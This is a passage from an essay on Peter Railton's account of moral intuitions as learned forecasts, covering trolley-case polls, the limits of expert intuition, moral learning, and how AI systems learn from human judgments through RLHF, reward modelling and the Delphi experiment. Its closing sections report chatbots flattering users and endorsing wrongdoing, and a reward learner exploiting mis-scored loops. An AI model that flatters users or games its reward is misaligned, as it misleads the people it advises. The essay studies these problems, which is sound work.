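The push raises the probability that the person is callous from 5 to 24 percent. If 90 percent of callous people and 80 percent of everyone else would pull the lever in Switch, pulling it raises that probability only to 5.6 percent. Pulling the lever is terrible to have to do, but most people could bring themselves to do it, so it is weak evidence of callousness.

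The answers about trust fit this explanation closely. No student would trust someone more for pushing in Footbridge or beckoning in Beckon, and nearly four in five would trust them less. In Switch and Wave, most would trust the person as much as before. Bus was the only case in which trust rose overall by a wide margin, with 41 percent trusting the person more and 20 percent less.

A sceptic could say that the students simply distrusted anyone who did what they had judged to be wrong. Railton replies that many of those who approved of the act must have been distrustful too. In Beckon, 58 percent said that they should not beckon, while 79 percent would trust someone less for doing it. Even if every student who opposed beckoning lost trust, the other 21 percent had to come from the 42 percent who favoured it. So at least half of those who thought they should beckon would be warier of a friend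 who did. For Footbridge the same calculation gives nearly half. (Attendance varied between the questions, so both figures are approximate.)

This reply also limits the character explanation. If students can approve of the push while distrusting the person who does it, their verdict on the act doesn't simply follow from their opinion of the person. Railton can use distrust to explain why pushing still feels wrong to someone who has decided in favour of it. To explain why other students decide against it, he needs to add that they let this feeling determine their verdict.

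He also has to explain why beckoning would take more callousness than diverting the trolley in Loop, when both use a man's body to stop it. Railton answers that the bystander in Beckon has to engage with the man as a person and exploit his trust. When he asked students which potential victim seemed closest in imagination, 65 percent chose the single man in Beckon and 58 percent the one in Footbridge, but only 28 percent chose the single worker in Switch and 16 percent the one in Wave. His answer is plausible, and the gesture does look like a betrayal. But Railton reports no figures for Loop on trust or closeness. He says that someone who diverts the trolley in Loop inspires neither more nor less trust. His theory depends on this prediction, which is also the one that would best distinguish it from the ban on using people as means.

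Bus also allows other explanations. The bystander has just been riding with the passengers, and 53 percent of the students felt closest to the five. That closeness might make them favour the shove directly, without any thought about character. Lucas and Livingston found in 2014 that people who felt more socially connected were more willing to approve of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge. Railton describes the shove as a kind of group self-defence in a city where everyone is at risk. That comes close to the contractualist view of Levine and colleagues, because people who all ride the buses might well agree in advance that anyone near the door should stop a bomber by whatever means necessary. The bomber's guilt may matter too, since nobody in the trolley cases is attacking anyone.

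### Is the distrust accurate?

A forecast of character should be right more often than chance, and Railton thinks this one is. He cites studies by Kahane and colleagues, Bartels and Pizarro, and Gao and Tang, which found that people more willing to push the man in Footbridge tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy. Kahane and colleagues also found that these people score lower on altruism. In other studies, willingness to make such sacrifices was associated with lower empathy, and Duke and Bègue found that it rose with blood alcohol level.

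These results support the students' suspicion but don't show that it produced their verdicts. Cushman would expect the same correlation, because someone who has never learned to feel bad about hurting people lacks the aversion that stops others from pushing, and will also do badly on a test of empathy. Railton even describes psychopathy as possibly a learning disorder, in which people fail to learn from bad outcomes to expect further harm. That description fits a theory of poorly trained habits about as well as a theory of poor models.

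The correlations also don't mean that most people who would push are callous. In the example above, 76 percent of those who pushed were not callous. A person can also conclude that they should push because they care a great deal about the five workers, or because they followed an argument. By the end of one of Railton's courses, 56 percent of 54 students said that they should push the man, and a term of ethics is unlikely to have made them less humane.

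Evidence from outside the classroom bears more directly on the character explanation. Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum found in 2013 that the personality people attributed to someone statistically accounted for part of their judgment of what that person did in a sacrifice case. This supports Railton, but such statistics can't easily establish whether people judged the person or the act first. An experimenter could make the order clearer by keeping the act the same and changing what it reveals about the person's character. If one man pushes without hesitating, and another pushes in tears after searching for any alternative, people should trust the second man more. On Railton's theory, his push should also feel less wrong, whereas a ban on using people as means applies equally to both pushes.

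Brain and imagery studies also allow more than one interpretation. The default mode network, a set of brain regions that people use to imagine other minds and future events, is more active in cases like Footbridge than in cases like Switch. Amit and Greene found that people approve of pushing more often when another task makes it harder for them to picture the scene. Railton concludes that the task disrupts a rich simulation and leaves people to count lives. But a vivid picture of a man falling could also set off a simple, trained aversion, which the task would weaken too by making the picture less vivid.

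### Forty students in a classroom

Railton calls his polls informal and no substitute for experiments. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question in the table. If 42 percent of a random sample of 38 people say they would beckon, the figure in the wider population could easily be anywhere from about 27 to 58 percent. So the poll can't establish that most people would refuse to beckon. The gap of 45 points between Beckon and Wave is too large to be due to chance in sampling, and Railton says the pattern hardly changes from year to year.

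The polls had other problems that a bigger class would not fix. The students weren't a random sample, and only about a quarter of them were women. They were also much more willing to push than most people. They often considered several cases in one session, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. After each vote, they saw a graph of everyone's answers before moving on to the next case. If Haidt is right that people readily move toward the opinions of those around them, some of the agreement in later polls came from seeing these graphs.

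Railton shows the results on purpose, because he wants students to investigate their own intuitions, and they tell him that this makes them answer seriously. But because students see the results, the polls can't separate private reflection from social influence. Railton also admits that Bus isn't a minimal comparison with Footbridge, since it changes the setting, the threat, the bystander's position and the guilt of one of the dead. He chose this approach because decades of minimal comparisons had left the puzzle unsolved. The polls are useful for finding hypotheses, and they show that some popular explanations don't cover the cases, but choosing between the remaining explanations requires controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time.

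### Verdicts that shift

If Footbridge keeps feeling wrong because people distrust the person who acts, their verdicts should be easier to change when nobody acts. Railton tested this with self-driving cars. He first asked whether society should program a car to swerve away from five pedestrians in a crosswalk if it would then kill one pedestrian on a side walkway. Of 33 students, 82 percent said yes. When swerving would instead send the car into a wall and kill its rider, only 38 percent of 37 students said yes. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported a similar difference in 2016. This difference looks like the one between Switch and Footbridge.

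At the next class, Railton asked the students where they had imagined themselves, and 66 percent said inside the car. After they saw this result, he asked the original question again, and 57 percent were now willing to sacrifice the rider. A week later the figure was 63 percent. The students had noticed whose position they were judging from, and Railton had encouraged them to try another, but they had no new facts about cars or crashes.

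This is a small example of what Railton means by moral learning. Impartiality is the first of his criteria, and the students became more impartial when they saw that they had been taking the rider's side. But the numbers are small, with about 14 students in favour of sacrificing the rider in the first poll and about 20 in the second. The question about where they had imagined themselves was also a strong hint that some of them had been biased, and students are good at working out what a teacher has in mind.

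Railton contrasts the quick change with Footbridge, which still troubles people after years of thought. He suggests that the cars have no driver whose psychology is in question, and that the students were choosing a general policy for a society in which everyone is sometimes a rider and sometimes a pedestrian. As with Bus, this second suggestion would suit a contractualist at least as well. His students' verdicts on Footbridge also moved, from 41 percent in favour of pushing in one poll to 56 percent at the end of a term. This change was smaller and slower, and the two figures may not come from the same class, but it suggests that the bad feeling about pushing is more lasting than the judgment that one shouldn't push.

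The cars also differ from Footbridge in a way unrelated to character. The rider's death is a side effect, as in Switch, because swerving would work just as well if the car were empty. A defender of the ban on using people as means would therefore expect resistance to fade once the students stopped imagining themselves in the seat. To separate the two explanations, Railton would need a case in which an automatic system uses someone's body to stop the threat, such as a railway safety barrier programmed to sweep a man off a footbridge when five others are in danger. If people came to accept the barrier as easily as his students accepted the swerving car, that would be good evidence that their objection to Footbridge had been about the person doing the pushing.

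## Whether a learned intuition is evidence about what is right

Even if Railton is right that people object to the push in Footbridge because they would distrust anyone who could do it, pushing might still be the right thing to do. A defender of moral intuitions therefore needs a reason to think the process behind them is accurate. Railton's reason is that people learn their intuitions, and that learning corrects mistakes.

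### From learning to trust

His defence comes to roughly this:

1. Experience corrects moral intuitions when the expectations behind them fail.
2. A process that keeps correcting its errors tends to become more accurate.
3. People may rely on such a process unless they have a particular reason to doubt it in the case at hand.
4. So people may rely on their moral intuitions unless they have such a reason.

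Children's trust in adults shows correction of this kind. Railton cites research in which 16-month-old infants paid extra attention when someone called an object by the wrong name. By age three or four, children use an adult's past accuracy to decide whether to believe that adult about a new word or a hidden object. As they get older, they become more willing to rely on an accurate stranger than on a less accurate caregiver. But it is much harder for a child to check an adult's claim that mocking foreigners is harmless fun than to notice the wrong name for a cup the child can see.

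Railton also notes that psychologists who have documented the errors of intuition rely heavily on people's answers to word problems, and that some well-known errors disappear when people can learn from feedback instead. This is a fair defence of intuitions about probability, but it weakens one of his own main examples, because Switch and Footbridge are word problems too, and nobody gets feedback on their answers. If intuition works best when people learn by doing, verdicts on trolley cases should be among the least reliable.

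### When experts can trust a hunch

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, and Klein had studied skilled ones, such as those of firefighters. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues to what will happen, and a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

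Firefighting meets both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Long-term political forecasting does not meet both, because history is too complicated to provide reliable cues. In a study that ran for about fifteen years, highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

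People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself. They call such environments "wicked", a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth.

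Strong confidence does little to distinguish good intuitions from bad ones. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that way. People tend to be confident when their information fits together well, even if the information is poor. Someone's certainty that an act is wrong is therefore weak evidence that it is.

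Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in a closely related one. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud. One review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among livestock judges but poor performance among court judges. A person may likewise have good moral intuitions about friends and bad ones about strangers, so it makes little sense to ask whether moral intuition in general is reliable.

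People are also inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. He built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models applied each clinician's usual approach without the lapses. If moral judgments are similar, the pattern in someone's verdicts deserves more trust than any single verdict. A machine that learned the pattern might judge better than the person, but it would repeat any mistake the person made consistently.

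Greene compares his dispute with Railton to this one, since the two agree about what makes intuitions reliable but disagree about how often moral intuitions qualify. However, a firefighter already knows that the aim is to put out the fire and save lives. Greene also requires a good trainer, one whose feedback rewards what is worth having, and in morality people disagree about what that is too.

### Breaking a promise to a friend

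Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and on Friday someone offers her a concert ticket. She can judge roughly how much trouble cancelling would cause from how firmly she promised, how much he has arranged around her, and whether he could find someone else. She has decades of experience of letting people down and being let down. If she cancels, she will probably find out within days how he took it. Her situation comes close to meeting both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so if cancelling feels wrong to her, that feeling is good evidence that cancelling would hurt him and damage the friendship.

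But friends often hide their disappointment. Suppose that each broken promise does harm worth −10, but the friend shows it only one time in four. The other times he shrugs, and she takes the harm to be 0. Her estimate will stay around −2.5, so she would cancel for a concert worth 4, even though the harm is two and a half times as great. More broken promises would not correct her estimate, because she can't tell when he is hiding his hurt. Remembering how she felt when she hid her own disappointment would help more.

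The friend may also respond in ways that neither of them notices. Railton (1986) observes in *Moral realism* that when people don't enjoy someone's company, they have unconscious ways of making that person stop enjoying theirs. The woman may find that the friendship has cooled and never connect this with the broken promises.

Her skill may not extend to every promise. Suppose she promised a dying friend that she would keep his letters. After his death, she could throw them away without anyone knowing. This may feel as wrong as letting down a living friend, but she can't have learned that from how people react after they have died. The feeling may be correct if a promise creates an obligation of its own, but if breaking promises is wrong only because it disappoints people and destroys trust, the feeling may be a habit that no longer fits the case. Her experience with living friends can't settle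 which explanation is right, because both usually imply the same answer in those cases.

Railton suggests that people's moral intuitions are broadly similar in areas where everyone faces similar problems, such as limiting violence, building trust, sharing scarce resources and caring for children. People also get frequent feedback in these areas. When people who have each learned from their own experience reach the same view, their agreement is much better evidence than several verdicts that all rest on one person's story.

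### When the victims cannot correct anyone

A slaveholder in nineteenth-century Virginia has had even more practice than the woman with the concert ticket. He deals with enslaved people every day. But slavery makes him rich, and his neighbours respect him for it. Suppose that his income is worth 5 to him and their respect 3. The people he enslaves suffer harm worth −100, but he feels only 2 percent of it through sympathy. His total reward is:

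5 + 3 − 2 = 6

His value estimate for owning slaves will settle at 6. He will then have no prediction error left to learn from, like the rat with the undetectable poison in its food.

The slaveholder's environment is also wicked in Hogarth's sense. An enslaved man who shows anger risks a whipping, so he hides it, and the slaveholder concludes that he is content. Like the physician with unwashed hands, the slaveholder creates the evidence that confirms his belief. The woman's friend might have hidden his feelings out of politeness, but he was free to complain.

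Enslaved people resisted by running away, working slowly and sometimes revolting. This gave slaveholders some feedback, but a surprise shows only that something in the learner's model is wrong, not what. A slaveholder who had expected obedience could conclude that slavery was unjust or that he needed stricter overseers. He had a financial incentive to draw the second conclusion, and his neighbours encouraged it too.

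People who harm distant strangers or animals may get no feedback. Suppose a man's chicken dinners are each worth 5 to him, and he has learned to expect that value. One evening he eats chicken just after watching a documentary about how the birds live, and the meal is worth −20. With a learning rate of 0.2, his estimate falls from 5 to 0. After five more ordinary dinners, it is back up to 3.36. If he learns only cached values, the pleasant meals will gradually erase what he learned from the documentary. If he also has a model of where chicken comes from, he can take the birds into account, but only when he thinks of them at dinner.

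Vivid stories can partly make up for missing experience. In *Moral Experience*, the philosopher James Hutton discusses a case from Richard Werner. Fred is a utilitarian who has concluded, after careful thought, that slavery would be justified in a few unusual situations. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery, and gives up utilitarianism because slavery now seems obviously wrong to him. Hutton argues that Fred learned this through emotion. Fred had already worked out what his theory implied, so he probably didn't simply notice a contradiction.

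The case is realistic, but it is weaker evidence against Fred's theory than he thinks. *Roots* shows slavery much as it really was, which was already wrong under Fred's theory. He had accepted slavery only where it would prevent greater evils, and the series doesn't show such a situation. Being moved also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since *The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 film that portrayed the Ku Klux Klan as heroes, moved its audiences.

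### What a moral forecast predicts

Whether the slaveholder's intuition is a mistaken forecast depends on what it is a forecast of. The table compares four possibilities.

| What the intuition predicts | What would reveal a mistake | The slaveholder's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| His own satisfaction | Disappointment | Correct, since he prospers |
| Other people's approval | Criticism from people he respects | Correct while his neighbours agree |
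| The welfare of everyone affected | Someone doing better or worse than he expected | Badly wrong |
| What he would want if fully informed | Wanting something else once he knew the facts | Wrong only if the facts would change what he wants |

Satisfaction is a reasonable target for many desires, such as the lawyer's wish to become a partner, but if it were the target of moral learning, a contented tyrant would be a good judge of right and wrong. Approval is easy to learn about, but with approval as the target, a lone abolitionist would be mistaken about slavery until she had persuaded enough of her neighbours.

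The welfare of everyone affected is the target of prediction that best fits the role Railton gives to sympathy, and it explains how a whole community can be wrong. But if it were the only target, anyone who thought it wrong to push the man in Footbridge to save more lives would have made a bad prediction. Railton deliberately leaves room for moral theories that reject this conclusion. He can say that welfare is one of the things moral intuitions predict, and the one about which experience can most clearly correct them.

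The appeal to full information comes from Railton's theory of what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism*, he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse because he is dehydrated. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons perfectly. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. On this theory, what is good for someone is roughly what they would want themselves to seek if they knew all the facts and reasoned well.

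The facts about Lonnie's body make water good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's advice only reflects those facts. Railton uses the case to explain two requirements for realism about value:

- Independence: the facts about value don't depend on what anyone thinks. Water is good for Lonnie even if he and everyone around him believe in milk.
- Feedback: people interact with these facts in ways that can influence what they think and do. If Lonnie drinks milk he will stay listless, while Tad, another dehydrated traveller, drinks water and recovers.

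This means that people's desires can be mistaken and that people can learn to correct them. They may not learn, though, as when Lonnie blames the local food for his condition.

Railton extends the theory from a person's good to moral rightness. On his account, moral rules concern the interests of everyone in a group, considered from no particular member's point of view. The slaveholder is wrong even if slavery serves his interests perfectly, because the interests of the people he enslaves count too. Railton jokingly calls his position "stark, raving moral realism". He thinks people know a fair amount about morality but that current moralities "could be wrong in quite general ways".

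Independence therefore lets us say that nearly everyone's intuitions are mistaken, but it also means that they may stay mistaken. Correcting them depends on feedback, which is weaker in morality than in Lonnie's case. Lonnie's mistake makes him ill, but the slaveholder's mistake harms other people, so the slaveholder learns from it only if he finds out what happens to them and cares.

Other philosophers doubt that Railton has found the right target even for a person's own good. Zhuang (2025) argues that the full-information account either has trouble explaining why its facts should guide anyone or is circular. If Lonnie-Plus is just Lonnie with more facts, someone can ask why Lonnie should follow Lonnie-Plus's wishes. If Lonnie should follow them because Lonnie-Plus sees what is truly good, the account assumes what it was meant to explain. The problem matters little in Lonnie's case, because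 he already wants to feel better, but it is more serious for things that are supposed to be good in themselves, which are Zhuang's main concern.

Full information may also fail to make someone care about others. Lane (2016), in *Empirical Psychology and its Effect on Natural Moral Realism*, argues that psychopaths are a problem for Railton's theory because their deficit is emotional rather than rational. Telling a psychopath more about his victims' pain might only make him better at causing it. Railton accepts that a rational person may have no reason to be moral. He imagines a knave who says, "Yes, my attitude is unjust", and asks why that should matter to him. Better forecasts wouldn't change the knave, though they would help someone who cares about others and has misjudged their situation.

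### If there are no moral facts

Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes and that there are no moral properties for those judgments to describe, but they can still accept much of the forecast account. Lane notes that Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, joined Railton in urging philosophers to rely more on psychology and less on guesswork.

For an expressivist, the woman can still be wrong about how her friend will react, and the slaveholder can still be wrong in thinking that the people he enslaves are content. Correcting these mistakes may change their attitudes. An expressivist can also condemn a slaveholder who knows exactly how much suffering he causes and doesn't mind, but the condemnation would express opposition to him rather than accuse him of missing a fact. Railton can say that this slaveholder is mistaken about what is right. But Railton's realism doesn't guarantee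 that the man has a reason to change, so it helps less in an argument with him than one might expect.

Rejecting moral realism does more damage to the argument for trusting learned intuitions, which depends on their becoming more accurate. Without moral facts, there is nothing moral for them to be accurate about. Someone who rejects realism could still trust intuitions to predict how actions will affect people, or perhaps what they themselves would still approve of if they learned more. Intuitions would be useful in either role, but they would not be evidence of what is right in the realist's sense.

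### Do intuitions need a defence?

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, from the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, is directed at philosophers who use intuitions as evidence, often by rejecting a theory because it permits something that seems obviously wrong. The paper accepts that people acquire moral intuitions through surprisingly sophisticated learning, including the kind of statistical inference that Nichols describes. But it argues that philosophers must still give reasons to trust their intuitions if they use them in arguments.

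The objection is sound, because a learner can process evidence well and still reach false conclusions, as people do when they learn prejudice from a skewed sample. Evolution probably made these learning processes sensitive to what affects the learner's own welfare, but the slaveholder's case shows that they can still be insensitive to what is right.

Railton begins his reply by conceding that learning and empathy "are not magic" and that, like perception, they provide only defeasible support, meaning support that further evidence can overturn. Greene quotes this passage from Railton's 2014 article. Railton also relies on Hume's point that reasoning, too, needs some default trust. Someone who gives a reason for trusting an intuition has to judge that the reason is good, and if every such judgment needed another reason, they would never finish.

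This is a good answer to anyone who demands a defence of every intuition before using any. The paper's demand is narrower, and the comparison with perception doesn't answer it. A stick in water looks bent, but people can feel that it is straight or pull it out and look again. They have no equally simple way to check a verdict on Footbridge. People who have to trust some intuitions don't have to trust them all, just as someone who relies on memory can doubt a memory from infancy.

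A philosopher can defend relying on an intuition by showing that it meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If the intuition is about promises between friends, the philosopher can point out that people get plenty of practice and usually learn how their friends react. An intuition about people living a thousand years from now needs some other argument, because no one gets that practice or feedback.

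Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, defends intuitions in a different way. Hutton accepts that people's emotions are unreliable but argues that people can still form reliable beliefs if they learn to notice warning signs, such as feeling uneasy about their own anger, being in a bad mood, or seeing that others are surprised by their reaction. Suppose that 60 of a woman's 100 emotional reactions are right. She notices warning signs in 30 of the 40 wrong ones and 6 of the 60 right ones, and forms no belief in those cases. She is left with 54 correct beliefs and 10 mistaken ones, so 84 percent of her beliefs are correct.

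Hutton's solution is for people who are already moderately virtuous, and it works only if the signs appear more often when an emotion is wrong than when it is right. Kahneman and Klein doubt that people are good at telling by introspection which of their intuitions are faulty, though people might do better with outside cues such as a friend's surprise. If the signs appeared in only 4 of the 40 wrong cases and still in 6 of the 60 right ones, noticing them would leave the woman's accuracy at 60 percent. The slaveholder may be even worse off, because his neighbours show no surprise when he feels contempt for the people he enslaves and might well be surprised if he felt pity.

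## What an AI system learns from human judgments

A woman who misjudges how much her friend minds a broken promise may later notice his disappointment and learn from it. An AI system trained on her judgments gets her conclusions, usually without her reasons, but not the years of experience behind them.

Chatbots learn partly from verdicts like hers. A company starts with a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. It can answer almost any question, but many of its answers are bad. The company then uses people's judgments to make good answers more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

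### From choices to scores

RLHF usually has three stages:

1. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The company fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.

The second stage usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

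P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. To fit the reward model, the company adjusts the scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. The scores can therefore rank two cruel answers but cannot show that both are cruel.

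In the third stage, the company also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the way it originally wrote. Shapira and colleagues give the ideal result of this training:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β(r_A − r_B))

Here β sets how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot originally wrote A and B equally often, the gap between their scores is 1, and β is 3. After training it writes A about 20 times as often as B, or 95 percent of the time, although more than a quarter of the people asked preferred B.

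### A forecast of a forecast

Someone who compares two pieces of advice usually hasn't tried either. On the forecast account, their choice depends on their prediction of how well each piece would work out, and the reward model learns to predict that prediction.

Suppose a man asks what to do about a colleague who took credit for his work. Answer A tells him that he is right to be furious and should expose her at the next team meeting. Answer B suggests asking her about it in private first. When people read the two answers, 73 percent prefer A. If the same people could follow each piece of advice and experience the results, only 40 percent would prefer A.

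The gap that fits a given percentage is the natural logarithm of the odds. For the first group of choices it is ln(0.73/0.27), or about +1.0. For the second it is ln(0.40/0.60), or about −0.4.

| When people choose | Prefer A | Fitted gap | Trained chatbot writes A (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reading the answers | 73% | +1.0 | 95% |
| After living with the results | 40% | −0.4 | 23% |

Collecting more ratings of the first kind doesn't bring the two gaps closer together. With 100 ratings, the company could be fairly sure that the first gap lies between 0.6 and 1.5. With 10,000, it could narrow this range to between 0.95 and 1.04. It would then be much more confident in a number that has the wrong sign for anyone who has to follow the advice. Testing the reward model on new raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because those raters would make the same forecast.

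The rat in the maze also corrected one forecast against another, but its final check was whether it found cheese, whereas the final check in ordinary RLHF is the rater's opinion.

### What choices reveal

A machine that learns from people's choices could recover their judgments, the value estimates behind those judgments, or the reward that trained the estimates. The difference matters when circumstances change. The café customer stopped going for lunch after the cook left. A machine that had copied this judgment would advise against the café, and so would one that had recovered the customer's estimate of −0.20. Both would still advise against it if the old cook came back. But a machine that had recovered the reward would have learned how much the customer enjoys good food, and could recommend the café as soon as it was told the cook was back.

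Despite their name, reward models may recover something closer to value estimates. Researchers usually assume that when people compare two short stretches of behavior, they prefer the one that collected more reward. Suppose that each step earns a reward of −1, and that two walkers start from the same place, one taking two steps toward the door and the other two steps away from it. Both have a total of −2, so on this assumption people should have no preference. But the second walker is now four steps farther from the door than the first, and will have 4 less reward by the time both reach it. Most people would presumably prefer the first walk because they consider what comes next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a formula based on this kind of shortfall described people's choices better than the usual one.

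In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out that if people choose this way, the standard method learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. That quantity already includes a forecast of what will happen later. Knox and colleagues think this is also a better interpretation of the scores that companies use to train chatbots.

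If such a quantity is mistaken for a reward, a perfect version of it would still favour the same actions as the true reward, but an imperfect version can cause strange behaviour. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the fit, so a learner may give each step around a loop a small positive score, and then it does best by going around forever. Knox and colleagues also assume that people know how well things would turn out if everyone acted perfectly from then on. On Railton's account, people have to learn this, so a machine recovers their estimates, including their mistakes.

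Other researchers try to work backward from behavior to reward, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult even when the person always makes the best possible choice. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same for every action fits any behavior. Doubling every reward changes no choices. And a person may never face a choice that would distinguish two possible rewards. For example, someone who takes the only bus to work doesn't reveal whether they would prefer a train. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that behavior is often a clumsy way to communicate. It is easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it yourself for several days so that a machine can work out what you want.

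Human error makes the problem harder. The woman with the concert ticket thought that a broken promise did harm worth 2.5, when it really did harm worth 10. Suppose a machine sees her cancel for a concert worth 4 but keep her promise when the concert is worth only 2. She may care fully about her friend and underestimate how hurt he is. Or she may know exactly how hurt he is and count his feelings at a quarter of their weight:

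2.5 × 1 = 10 × 0.25 = 2.5

Both explanations fit everything she does. If the first is correct, a helpful machine should tell her how her friend feels, but if the second is correct, she already knows.

If she stops cancelling after being told, she may have cared all along, or the conversation may have made her care more. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the same behavior fits more than one combination of what a person wants and how they go about getting it. Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve this, and neither does choosing the simplest explanation. Researchers have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they can't get from observation alone.

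The forecast account could supply part of what is missing, because it describes how rewards produce estimates. After the second lunch, the café customer's estimate rose from 2 to 3.6. If the learning rate is 0.2, the reward must have been 2 + 1.6/0.2, or 10. If it is 0.4, the same rise implies a reward of 6. So the account helps only if researchers can measure how people learn separately from what rewards them. Even then, they would recover the rewards that trained the person, which for the slaveholder were mostly money and his neighbours' respect.

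### The Delphi experiment

People's judgments may still be the best available material for a machine to learn from, because they summarize experience the machine lacks. Like the experienced nurse, people may be unable to state what they have learned, but a machine might learn it anyway by studying enough of their judgments.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and elsewhere tested this on a large scale with Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2025) describes how they trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, made mainly by educated white Americans who did small paid tasks online. The researchers took the idea from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect people's verdicts on many cases and look for the pattern behind them.

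Delphi matched the raters' verdicts on new examples 92.8 percent of the time. Without special training, OpenAI's GPT-3 matched them 60.2 percent of the time and GPT-4 79.5 percent, though both are now old models. Delphi's verdicts also changed with the details of a situation. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Across 259 situations, an added detail always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's verdicts. When the researchers also counted the size of the change, Delphi and people agreed 74.5 percent of the time.

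This is good evidence that verdicts contain knowledge nobody has written down as a rule, since the raters never specified what could justify killing a bear. But much of the knowledge may not have come from their verdicts. Delphi reached 86.9 percent with only a thousandth of the training examples, which suggests that the underlying language model had already learned a lot from ordinary text and needed only a few verdicts to learn how to apply it.

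Delphi's judgments also reflected the limits of its raters' experience. It classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. After the researchers put Delphi online in 2021, visitors easily got it to make racist and sexist statements, and the researchers added disclaimers within days. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. These answers are in a sensible order, but few of the raters can have had much experience of parents who spend millions on presents.

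The researchers also checked whether Delphi agreed that people of 213 identities have each of 38 human rights. It was wrong in 1.3 percent of cases overall, and in about 6 percent of those about groups defined by social class, such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, the error rate fell to 0.2 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the world's injustices. A simpler explanation is that a statement like "poor people have the right to own property" can be either a moral claim or a report of how things are, and Delphi sometimes took such statements as reports.

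A similar confusion affects the training data. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi treats nonmoral judgments as moral ones. Delphi called drinking soy milk bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and said that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions on purpose, because they doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between conventions and morality. Still, most four-year-olds can tell them apart, and a bare verdict of "bad" doesn't show which kind of rule an action breaks.

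Some of Delphi's errors involved the law and emergencies. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. But an emergency might, so Delphi couldn't get such cases right just by learning that breaking the law is bad.

To improve Delphi's training sample, the researchers selected 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the public site, many of them about race or gender, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. After also training on these, Delphi made errors about human rights in 0.7 percent of cases, roughly half as many as before. Railton would expect this if prejudice comes from skewed evidence. But the 92.8 percent figure measures Delphi's agreement with more raters of the same kind, so a mistake the raters shared wouldn't lower it. Jiang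 and colleagues accept that Delphi predicts what people think and isn't ready to tell anyone what to do.

### Answers that please

Delphi's raters mostly judged situations that didn't involve them, but chatbot users often ask about their own lives and may prefer an answer because it takes their side. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

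Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51 percent of cases on average. Reddit users can be wrong, but the result held when the researchers used other people's verdicts instead.

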